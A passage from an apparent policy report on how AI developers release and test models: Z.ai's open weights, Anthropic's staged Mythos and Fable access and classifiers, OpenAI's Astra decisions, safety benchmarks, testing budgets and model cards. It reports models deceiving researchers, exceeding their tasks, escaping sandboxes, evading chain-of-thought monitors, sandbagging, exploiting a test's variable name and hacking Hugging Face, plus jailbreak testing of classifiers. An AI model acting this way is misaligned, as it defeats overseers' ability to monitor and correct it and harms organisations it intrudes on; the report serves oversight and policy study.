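Commercial need explains part of Z.ai's behaviour. Free weights attract developers, some of whom then pay for the company's hosted service. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the service offers abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the price. But publishing the weights also lets rival hosts sell the same model. Delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights was both cautious and commercially useful, because customers had to get access through Z.ai until the weights came out. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the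 company would accept a loss for safety.

American policy probably increased demand for GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model one day after the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, according to the same article. The restriction gave foreign customers a reason to prefer weights that no government could withdraw from them.

The evidence about Chinese policy is more indirect. Tse and colleagues cite China's Global AI Governance Initiative as one source for the argument that open models help poorer countries take part in AI development. They also cite a national standards committee, TC260, which wants model developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and tell users about risks. Both are compatible with publishing weights, and the committee advises managing open release rather than ending it. This makes publication easier for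 a Chinese company but doesn't show that anyone in government asked for it.

A shortage of staff is a weaker explanation. Z.ai runs a hosted service, found security partners for GLM-5.3 and assigned three people to help write a risk framework, so it could also have retrained its model to test the worst case and published the results, at least on a smaller budget than OpenAI's. A staff shortage might explain why it needed outside partners to evaluate GLM-5.3, but it can't explain why Z.ai gave them only two weeks.

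## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra: release by user group at the largest laboratories

Z.ai let selected partners try GLM-5.3 two weeks before it let anyone download the weights. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also gave selected users first access to their strongest hacking models, but neither has published the weights, so both companies can still decide after launch who uses these models and for what.

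### A head start for fifty organisations

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the public. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before that happened.

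Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and listed eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits (Quartz, 2026), or about $2 million for each organisation if divided equally.

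By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 per partner in two months, and each flaw needs a fix that someone must write, test and distribute. The total is Anthropic's own figure for flaws found, so it does not show how much safer the software had become. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements.

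The head start probably lasted only months, since GLM-5.3 followed in August. However, GLM-5.3 may have been less capable than Mythos Preview.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic says the difference is a set of classifiers that check Fable's traffic for misuse.

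If a hospital technician asks Fable to write a program that breaks into a server, to test the server's security, the cybersecurity classifier may flag the request. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead, and the technician sees a notice about the switch. A Glasswing partner could send the same request to Mythos 5 without going through that classifier.

Fable's classifiers also cover most requests about biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic feared that a competitor could copy Fable's abilities this way and release them without safeguards. It set the classifiers to be cautious, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though a biologist would have triggered them far more often than a novelist.

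The arrangement is only as safe as the classifiers. Outsiders in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards for almost any request. But UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing, so hours of testing are a poor guide to how hard a safeguard is to break.

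Anthropic launched Fable anyway. It thinks nobody can completely rule out universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before people use them widely. This is reasonable for a company that hosts its own model, because it can update the classifiers for every user once it learns of an attack. To help detect attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and promises not to train on it.

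| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, subject to security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with all classifiers |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity classifiers |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with narrower classifiers |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Security and life-science organisations that apply and pass vetting |

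Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic could not say clearly when it would open the model to more vetted users. By November Anthropic had two standing programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In early tests, the public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both these figures and the claim that the safeguards are as robust as before come from Anthropic.

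Anthropic's other models had meanwhile gained the dangerous abilities too. In one Anthropic test, models try to rediscover 1,829 flaws that are already public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards off, compared with 78.3% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Security teams can now apply for advanced hacking abilities on Opus and Sonnet as well as Mythos. The release decision is now more about who may make certain requests of a model than who may use it.

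### A withdrawal within weeks

Later in June the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Anthropic says it restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations once the government approved. It also restored access to Fable 5.

Anthropic could withdraw its models from all users, which Microsoft could not do with WizardLM 2. Anthropic did so because of export controls, not because a test had gone wrong. Customers who had built their work around Fable lost access through no fault of their own. A developer's ability to withdraw a hosted model makes access safer, but it is also a risk for customers who depend on that model.

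### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level above High, the level it used in the gpt-oss decision. OpenAI describes a model as High in cybersecurity if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws their makers don't know about, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

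- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It confirmed the level on 1 September, after further tests.

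OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows why ordinary test scores were not enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. But some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. While working on these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

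Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy of the browser it attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

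The outside results were less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Since the definition of Critical depends on hardened systems, OpenAI could have used these results to argue for the lower level. To its credit, it chose the higher level, which meant more delay and tighter restrictions on its main product.

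OpenAI was also more open about its biology thresholds than it had been with gpt-oss. In one of the new tests for the Critical level, a model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and set a provisional threshold of 9.40. Lower scores are better, and Astra scored 13.13. The company also explained that it was retiring an older test because a variable name contained "single_true", from which some interim versions of the model worked out that exactly one answer was right.

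### The order of access to Astra

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when only employees use it, so controls on Astra began inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, limited early use by staff, and required it to pass alignment tests before more staff could use it for coding. A monitoring system alerts people who can stop a task.

OpenAI tightened these controls partly because of an accident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and Astra's test results as the two reasons for strengthening safeguards.

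OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers got access that day and other paying customers were to follow, while people on the free and cheapest plans got no access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version helps with defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but blocks requests to create exploits.

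OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to advanced hacking abilities. Members of Daybreak Blue, part of the company's programme for trusted users, were next, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In June, Axios had described an earlier version of this approach, in which OpenAI reserved unrestricted access for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners.

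For everyone else, OpenAI combines several safeguards. Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers outside the model. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

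A second set of classifiers checks whether the model itself is exceeding its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this system might stop long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through the API ends.

### Monitoring a model that can hide its reasoning

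Much of this monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

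OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide. In one simulation of a hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. However, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

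According to the Macedonian news site Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is better at concealing its actions than earlier Claude models, especially when nobody can see its reasoning. Anthropic argues that this ability is still low in absolute terms.

In another of the company's tests, which used more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners had received in June. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

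### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

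Either description gives a different kind of reason from the one behind the Critical label. Vetting users protects against deliberate misuse, but it does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions when an honest customer uses it, so restricting GPT-6.1 to trusted users would not have solved the problem.

The decision is good evidence that a large laboratory will give up a planned launch because of its own test results. It was also easier for OpenAI than it would be for a start-up with one product, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and two other GPT-6 models had come out the week before.

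OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Outsiders can't judge from the timing alone whether OpenAI rushed the release. They would need to see both versions' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

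### Judging one's own case

Both companies choose their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. *Path to Astra* presents the final judgement as what "we believe". Neither it nor Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 names who approved the release. For gpt-oss, however, OpenAI had identified its Safety Advisory Group as the body that reviewed the results.

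OpenAI and Anthropic both invite outside groups to test their models. OpenAI says that UK AISI and Apollo Research evaluated Astra's alignment, while Irregular tested its hacking ability and SecureBio its biology capabilities. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. These tests produced results that the companies had no commercial reason to want, and the companies published some of them.

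Neither launch announcement describes an outside tester with the power to stop a release. UK AISI's progress towards a jailbreak did not delay Fable 5. Outside testing makes it harder for a company to hide a problem, but the company still decides how much it matters.

A small developer would also learn little from these announcements about the resources such a process requires. Neither gives staff numbers, a budget or total testing time. The published figures mostly concern the amount of testing: the 1,000 hours of bug bounty, the 1,800 sandbox tasks, and a simulation in which OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. The process also requires people to write the tests, read the results and be on call for what OpenAI describes as a round-the-clock response to new jailbreaks.

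### Large partners and small defenders

Most of the named Glasswing partners are among the world's largest technology companies, which already had good security teams. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software needed help more but was less likely to get it. In Commey's model, this volunteer is the defender who can't find a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model.

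The best reply is that people benefit from the fixes even if they can't use the model. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to search for flaws in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, Help Net Security reported. Anyone who updates Firefox gets those repairs. Giving the model first to the makers of software that billions of people use was a sensible way to protect the most people quickly.

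That reply doesn't help software the partners aren't looking at, or a hospital with its own unusual system. Anthropic has partly met the objection by inviting more organisations and opening its programmes to applications. Companies on its Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. But a volunteer project is unlikely to have an Enterprise contract, and a defender under attack doesn't have time for an application. In July Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after a commercial model refused to help it.

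### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

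The case for the change resembles the replication argument about GPT-2. It holds that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from developers who take less care. But the new condition removes the promise just when keeping it would require a sacrifice. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a competitor is close behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been close competitors throughout 2026.

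Anthropic replied publicly in August that its safety measures were solid enough and it had no need to slow down, days before OpenAI announced its own pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies have since said that it would make sense to pace development, after a series of incidents in which their test models got into other organisations' systems. An agreement between them would remove the excuse that a rival will carry on regardless. Until there is one, each company's managers will decide case by case whether to pause.

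## Shared tools for testing and documenting a model

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote many of the tests for Mythos and Astra themselves and have staff to interpret the results. The imaginary team of five that must decide by Friday has no such staff, so it has to rely on tests, templates and advice that others have published. Most of these are free, but they are designed for users who have things a small developer may lack, such as a clear idea of what could go wrong.

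### A catalogue for newer developers

The Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet lists more than 250 tools and resources for people who build text, image and speech foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many uses. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) say in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* that they wrote the catalogue for newer, smaller and mid-sized teams, including those that only fine-tune an existing model. They expect companies with many users, such as Google, OpenAI and Meta, to follow stricter practices. EleutherAI, which helped compile the catalogue, hoped it would introduce newer developers to good release practices as well as the technical work.

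The entries follow the stages of a project, from finding data to choosing a licence and monitoring use. Each contributor searched an area they knew well and picked resources that were popular, useful and well documented. They also included some lesser-known ones, such as catalogues of data in less common languages. Longpre and colleagues call these criteria "incomplete and subjective", and they kept some resources that contradict each other to show readers that opinion was divided. Being listed is therefore a recommendation, and users still have to check that a tool is secure and suits their project.

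The search also found gaps. Most resources were for text, particularly English. Popular safety tests used artificial prompts instead of real users' prompts. Many developers published scores without the prompts and code needed to repeat the tests. Most tests also examined a model alone, although people usually use it through an interface with filters, which affect how much harm it can do.

Longpre and colleagues also noticed that researchers tend to launch striking projects of their own instead of improving shared ones, because new projects bring more credit. The Cheatsheet may have been neglected for the same reason. Its contents date from March 2024, and Longpre and colleagues last revised the accompanying paper in February 2025. The website, *Foundation Model Resources*, describes the catalogue as a living document, and anyone can propose an entry. But in May 2026 the line "Citation coming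 soon" was still on its *Contribute* page, nearly two years after the paper came out. This is weak evidence of neglect, since people may have added entries without updating that line. The advice on documentation and licences is probably still useful, but a team looking for tests in late 2026 should also check which ones developers of recent models have used.

### Software for running the tests

The catalogue includes EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs a model through many public tests. For a multiple-choice question, it can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. For an open question, it collects the model's written answer and marks it by a fixed rule.

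A team could write such a program itself, but its scores would be hard to compare with anyone else's. Longpre and colleagues list choices that change a result, including the wording of the prompt, whether it contains worked examples, how much randomness the developer allows in the answers, and how the answers are marked. A developer who makes these choices in private can try several combinations and publish the one that scores best. Longpre and colleagues therefore advise rerunning a rival's test with public code when the rival hasn't released its own. With the harness, the team can run identical tests on its own model and three popular ones, which it needs to do to argue from marginal risk.

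Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute made public in May 2024, is better suited to tests in which a model takes many steps, such as solving a hacking puzzle with a command line. The developer provides the tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that grades the outcome. The model's commands can run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep them away from the rest of the machine.

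Both programs require coding skills, which a team that has trained a model can be expected to have. Inspect's agent tests also require someone who can set up the sandbox properly. OpenAI has far more security staff than a university laboratory, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. A small team's model is probably much less capable, but the team should still disconnect the test machine from the internet.

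Neither program decides what to test. A team can run fifty benchmarks overnight and learn nothing about the one danger that its model adds.

### A shared safety benchmark

The Cheatsheet lists several ready-made safety tests. HarmBench covers 18 red-teaming methods, and XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The Cheatsheet also mentions a benchmark that MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, was still planning at the time. MLCommons released it in December 2024 as AILuminate.

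The first full version of MLCommons' safety benchmark has 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, suicide, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. Other models judge the answers, and the tested system receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. The grade depends largely on how often the system gives unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models.

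The AILuminate test saves a small developer from inventing its own categories, and customers can understand the grade without knowing how the test works. However, it was built for general-purpose chatbots that answer one message at a time. It isn't useful for developers of DNA models, and it can miss a chatbot that refuses a request at first but complies after a long conversation.

An open-weight model's grade is useful to a school that plans to run the model unchanged, but it can't replace a worst-case fine-tuning test like the one on gpt-oss.

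AILuminate hasn't become a universal standard. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no single broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. Organisations differ in the number of attempts they allow, the attackers they assume and the judges they use, so published safety scores are a poor basis for comparison. To compare its model with rivals, the team would have to run the rival models itself.

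### A testing budget

Suppose the team has 10,000 test prompts. Each prompt and its answer take up 1,000 tokens. The team collects five answers to each prompt, because a model's answers vary, and tests three versions of its model:

10,000 × 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 150 million tokens

At 5,000 tokens a second, the run takes about 8.3 hours. If the model fits on one processor, the run costs about $69 at the $8.25 an hour used in the earlier hosting example. If the model needs eight processors to reach the same speed, the run costs $550. Using a second model to mark the answers might double either figure.

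The run produces 150,000 answers. If the marking model flags 2% of them as possibly harmful, somebody has to read 3,000 answers, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. The team also wants twenty specialists, in fields such as biology, computer security and child protection, to spend a week trying to make the model misbehave.

| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the automated tests | 8.3 processor-hours | $69 |
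| Reading the flagged answers, at $100 an hour | 100 hours | $10,000 |
| Twenty specialists for 40 hours each, at $100 an hour | 800 hours | $80,000 |

These numbers are invented, and the team could reduce the larger ones by reading 300 of the flagged answers instead of all 3,000 and hiring two specialists instead of twenty. That would still cost $9,000, about 130 times as much as the automated run. Cheaper processors wouldn't help much, because nearly all the money pays for people's judgement.

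The team needs a chemist to judge whether a poison recipe in the model's answer would work, because an automated marker can recognise that the answer discusses a poison but can't reliably assess the recipe. The chemist might also notice that the model is harmless on every question in the set but gives dangerous help on one that nobody thought to include.

Testers also have to estimate the uncertainty in a model's scores. Suppose one version of the model gives harmful answers to 2% of 500 biology prompts and another to 3%. The difference of one percentage point has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the team has no good reason to call the first version safer. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

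Collecting five answers to each prompt makes occasional harmful answers easier to find. If a prompt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, a single attempt will usually miss the problem, while five attempts have a 41% chance of revealing it. An attacker running a private copy of the model can make thousands of attempts. Five answers to each of 500 prompts still don't amount to 2,500 independent prompts, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer once is likely to do so again.

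Old tests can be hard to interpret too. Ulurmak and Kurban also describe a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together. This matters less to a small developer than to a large one, because a test that can no longer separate the strongest models may still separate a university's model from them, or show that the university's latest version is worse than the previous one.

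### Deciding what to worry about

Every safety test is based on a threat model, an idea of who might cause harm with the model and how. A developer that reuses a test also adopts its threat model. Longpre and colleagues complain that many lists of harms only categorize existing tests, when they should be based on studies of real users. A team that starts from such a list may carefully measure a danger that its model hardly affects.

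Developers' own instincts aren't a reliable substitute for shared tools. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks that developers described on Hugging Face with 869 real incidents in a public database. Developers mostly wrote about technical problems, such as bias and a model's limitations, which accounted for more than half of the harms in the database. But the largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which developers mentioned much less. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers find these harms hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. News reports record real events, but they are an imperfect guide because they favour dramatic and visible harms.

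Two sets of guidance can help a team think through its threats. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil-society groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. Developers say how capable their model is and how they intend to release it, and get a list of suggested practices. The list depends on these two factors rather than the developer's size, so a small team with a modest model has less to do than one with a frontier model. For the most capable models, the guidance recommends starting with staged or restricted access. The organisation followed this in 2024 with work on open models, which divides precautions among the original developer, the people who adapt the model and the platforms that host it. This suits small developers, who often can't do everything themselves.

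*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), from the US standards agency NIST, addresses more serious misuse. It recommends that developers predict how people might misuse a model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and measure the risk before release. Precautions should be proportionate to the risk, so a small developer has grounds for doing less if its model is weak, but not if its model is dangerous. NIST issued a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the guidance. The draft is voluntary, so a team can use it as a checklist but can't cite it as a standard it has met.

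A developer using either document still needs people with the expertise to do the work. A team with no biologist can follow NIST's advice to estimate the risk from a biology model and still be badly wrong.

### Other languages, hazardous questions and time

Many ready-made safety tests assume that users write in English. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which jailbreaks worked much better in other languages. This is a problem for small developers, because a model for a neglected language is one of the more useful things they can build. The makers of a Yoruba chatbot could translate 1,000 English prompts by machine in minutes, but a fluent speaker would have to check that each threat or insult still made sense. They would also need to write new prompts about local scams, politics and slang, because a translated American test would not cover them.

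Tests of dangerous knowledge are difficult to handle safely because the questions that could show whether a model helps someone make a weapon, and good answers to them, are sensitive. Large developers can keep such questions private, as OpenAI did for some of its biology tests. Small developers mostly use public question sets such as WMDP-Bio. A high score on such a set doesn't establish that the model could help with an attack. Public questions can also end up in later models' training data, so that a model scores well by remembering the answers.

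A team that gets private questions has to store them where other users of the university's computers can't read them. It also has to decide who may see the model's answers and when to delete them. It can't casually send those answers to a commercial model for marking, because this would pass hazardous material to another company, and the commercial model might refuse to read it.

The tests are also of little use to a team that can't act on a bad result. The automated run in the example takes one night, but if it shows that the model knows too much about pathogens, the team may not be able to afford to filter the data and train again. It can then delay the release past the Friday deadline, keep the model on its own servers or publish anyway.

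Testing earlier would give the team more choices. At the same rates, running the tests on one unfinished version of the model costs about $23, so the team could test several versions during training. An early version may lack abilities that the finished model will have, but the team would find any worrying result while it still had computing time left.

### Model cards

The usual place to publish a model's test results is its model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019, and Hugging Face adopted it for the models it hosts. A Hugging Face card is a text file with a short machine-readable header. It usually has sections on training, evaluation, intended uses, limitations and environmental impact, but developers can leave most of them blank.

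Many do, as three large studies of Hugging Face show. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) used software to look for each section in every model card on the site in October 2022. In July 2024, Rao and colleagues searched for sections about risk. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models as of January 2026.

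| Study | Models | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 data | 32,111 with a card | Training section: 74.3%; limitations: 17.4%; evaluation: 15.4% |
| Rao and colleagues, 2024 data | 461,181 with a card | Any section about risk: 14%; a section with real content: 2% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 data | The 500 most downloaded | A card: 99.6%; safety-specific fields: 75.2%; an acceptable use policy: 21.2% |

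Chae and colleagues looked only at popular models, so the table doesn't show a recovery between 2024 and 2026. Popular models already had better cards in 2022, when 39% of the top 100 had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Chae and colleagues also measured safety content by searching for keywords, and found words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards in the documentation of 256 models. But a card can contain such a word without reporting any test.

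Rao and colleagues found that, of the 64,116 cards with a section about risk, 52,983 still had Hugging Face's template text, which asks the developer to describe the risks. A few others only pointed to another card. The remaining 9,668 described risks, but many used copied text. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 distinct risk sections.

Missing documentation does little harm when few people use the model. In 2022 fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Gaps in the documentation of models that people do use are more serious. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn the public information about 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into standard inventories. Every inventory had all the fields that the format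 requires, so a regulator that checked only those fields would have passed them all. But the part that should come from the model card, including limitations and safety risks, was on average only 19.51% complete.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports more favourable results. Of the 100 cards it sampled, over 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. Because the sample was small and chosen to span different types of model, it is weaker evidence of ordinary practice than the large counts.

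### Why developers leave the risk section blank

Writing a model card doesn't take long. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each took about 40 minutes, which would cost $67 at the specialists' rate in the testing budget. The models' weekly downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, which gives developers a self-interested reason to write cards. But the employee was an AI researcher, and the 40 minutes covers only the writing, so a developer also needs time to run any safety tests it reports.

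Writing the risk section of a model card also takes a different kind of thinking from describing technical details. Hugging Face's research found that developers considered limitations and intended uses the hardest parts of a card to write. In interviews for *RiskRAG* (2025), developers said they concentrated on technical details and often overlooked risks. The paper's tool, also called RiskRAG, suggests risks and remedies based on other models' cards and reports of past incidents. Developers who saw its suggestions described them as inspiring.

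Such a tool could help a team that doesn't know where to start, but it could also make an untested model look well documented. In 2022, software for training models had written about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, because it can estimate emissions while it runs. Software can't observe future misuse in the same way. The team should test the suggested risks and publish the results instead of the list.

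A shortage of money or staff doesn't seem to explain most of the variation in documentation among well-known developers. Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity had almost no connection with how much governance information its model card contained. Cards from the same developer resembled one another, which suggests that each developer's own habits matter more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, also attributes differences in what companies tell users to choice more than to constraints. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs were among the most open, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI disclosed almost nothing, even though Alibaba is far larger than Writer or AI21 Labs.

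According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models that disclosed their training data received over 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Leaving out this information weakens the rest of a model's documentation, because users can't check whether the training data included the test questions.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. It would list the other models that influenced the model, for example by generating its training data, and describe how the developer trained it to behave. It would also replace warnings such as "may generate harmful content" with reproducible test results. A small team could report these in a few lines. It might write that the model gave unsafe advice in 12 of 500 English conversations about self-harm, that most of the failures came after the fifth message, and that nobody had tested other languages or retrained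 copies. Listing what was not tested takes almost no work, and a hospital in Lyon would learn from it that it needs to run its own tests in French.

### Evaluators who work without a fee

Several public bodies and non-profits test models or help with tests, and they don't all depend on fees from developers. The UK AI Security Institute lent staff to EleutherAI for *Deep Ignorance*, and CAISI and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2. METR and SecureBio have reviewed large companies' work, and RAND is building its risk calculator for developers of biology tools. Other developers sometimes help, as OpenAI did with Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2.

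Evaluators tend to give this help to projects that interest them. EleutherAI had a research question that mattered to governments, and GLM-5.2 was a leading open-weight model. Five unknown developers with an ordinary chatbot have neither advantage, so they would do better to ask for something small, such as an hour's criticism of their test plan, or to offer a university group a joint paper. A team with a specialised biology model has a stronger case for an institute's help.

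Outsiders can test a downloadable model without asking permission, but few models attract much attention. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face and found that only 8.5% had any comments or proposed changes. People may discuss a model elsewhere, but developers who publish weights can't count on outsiders to find the faults.

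Free testing also tends to come late. CAISI, for example, finished assessing GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had published the weights. To get results before release, a developer has to send evaluators a private copy of the model and agree to wait for their answer. The team of five could do that while spending almost no money, if it gave up its Friday deadline.

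## Shared tools for controlling access and use

Developers can use shared tools to release models as well as to test them. Hugging Face lets developers require people to complete a form before downloading a model. Companies publish free classifiers that screen messages, and a non-profit maintains software for reviewing what the classifiers flag. Public databases accept reports of flaws.

These tools can do more when the developer hosts the model than when it publishes the weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever surrounds it. ChatGPT, for example, combined a language model with a separate content filter. If the team of five hosts its model, it releases a system and can enforce a filter on every request. Publishing the weights releases only the model,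 and anyone who runs a copy can leave out any filter the team supplies with it.

### How a gated download works

According to Hugging Face's documentation, *Gated models*, anyone who wants a gated model's files must log in and agree to share a username and email address with the developer. Apertus 1.5 is gated in this way.

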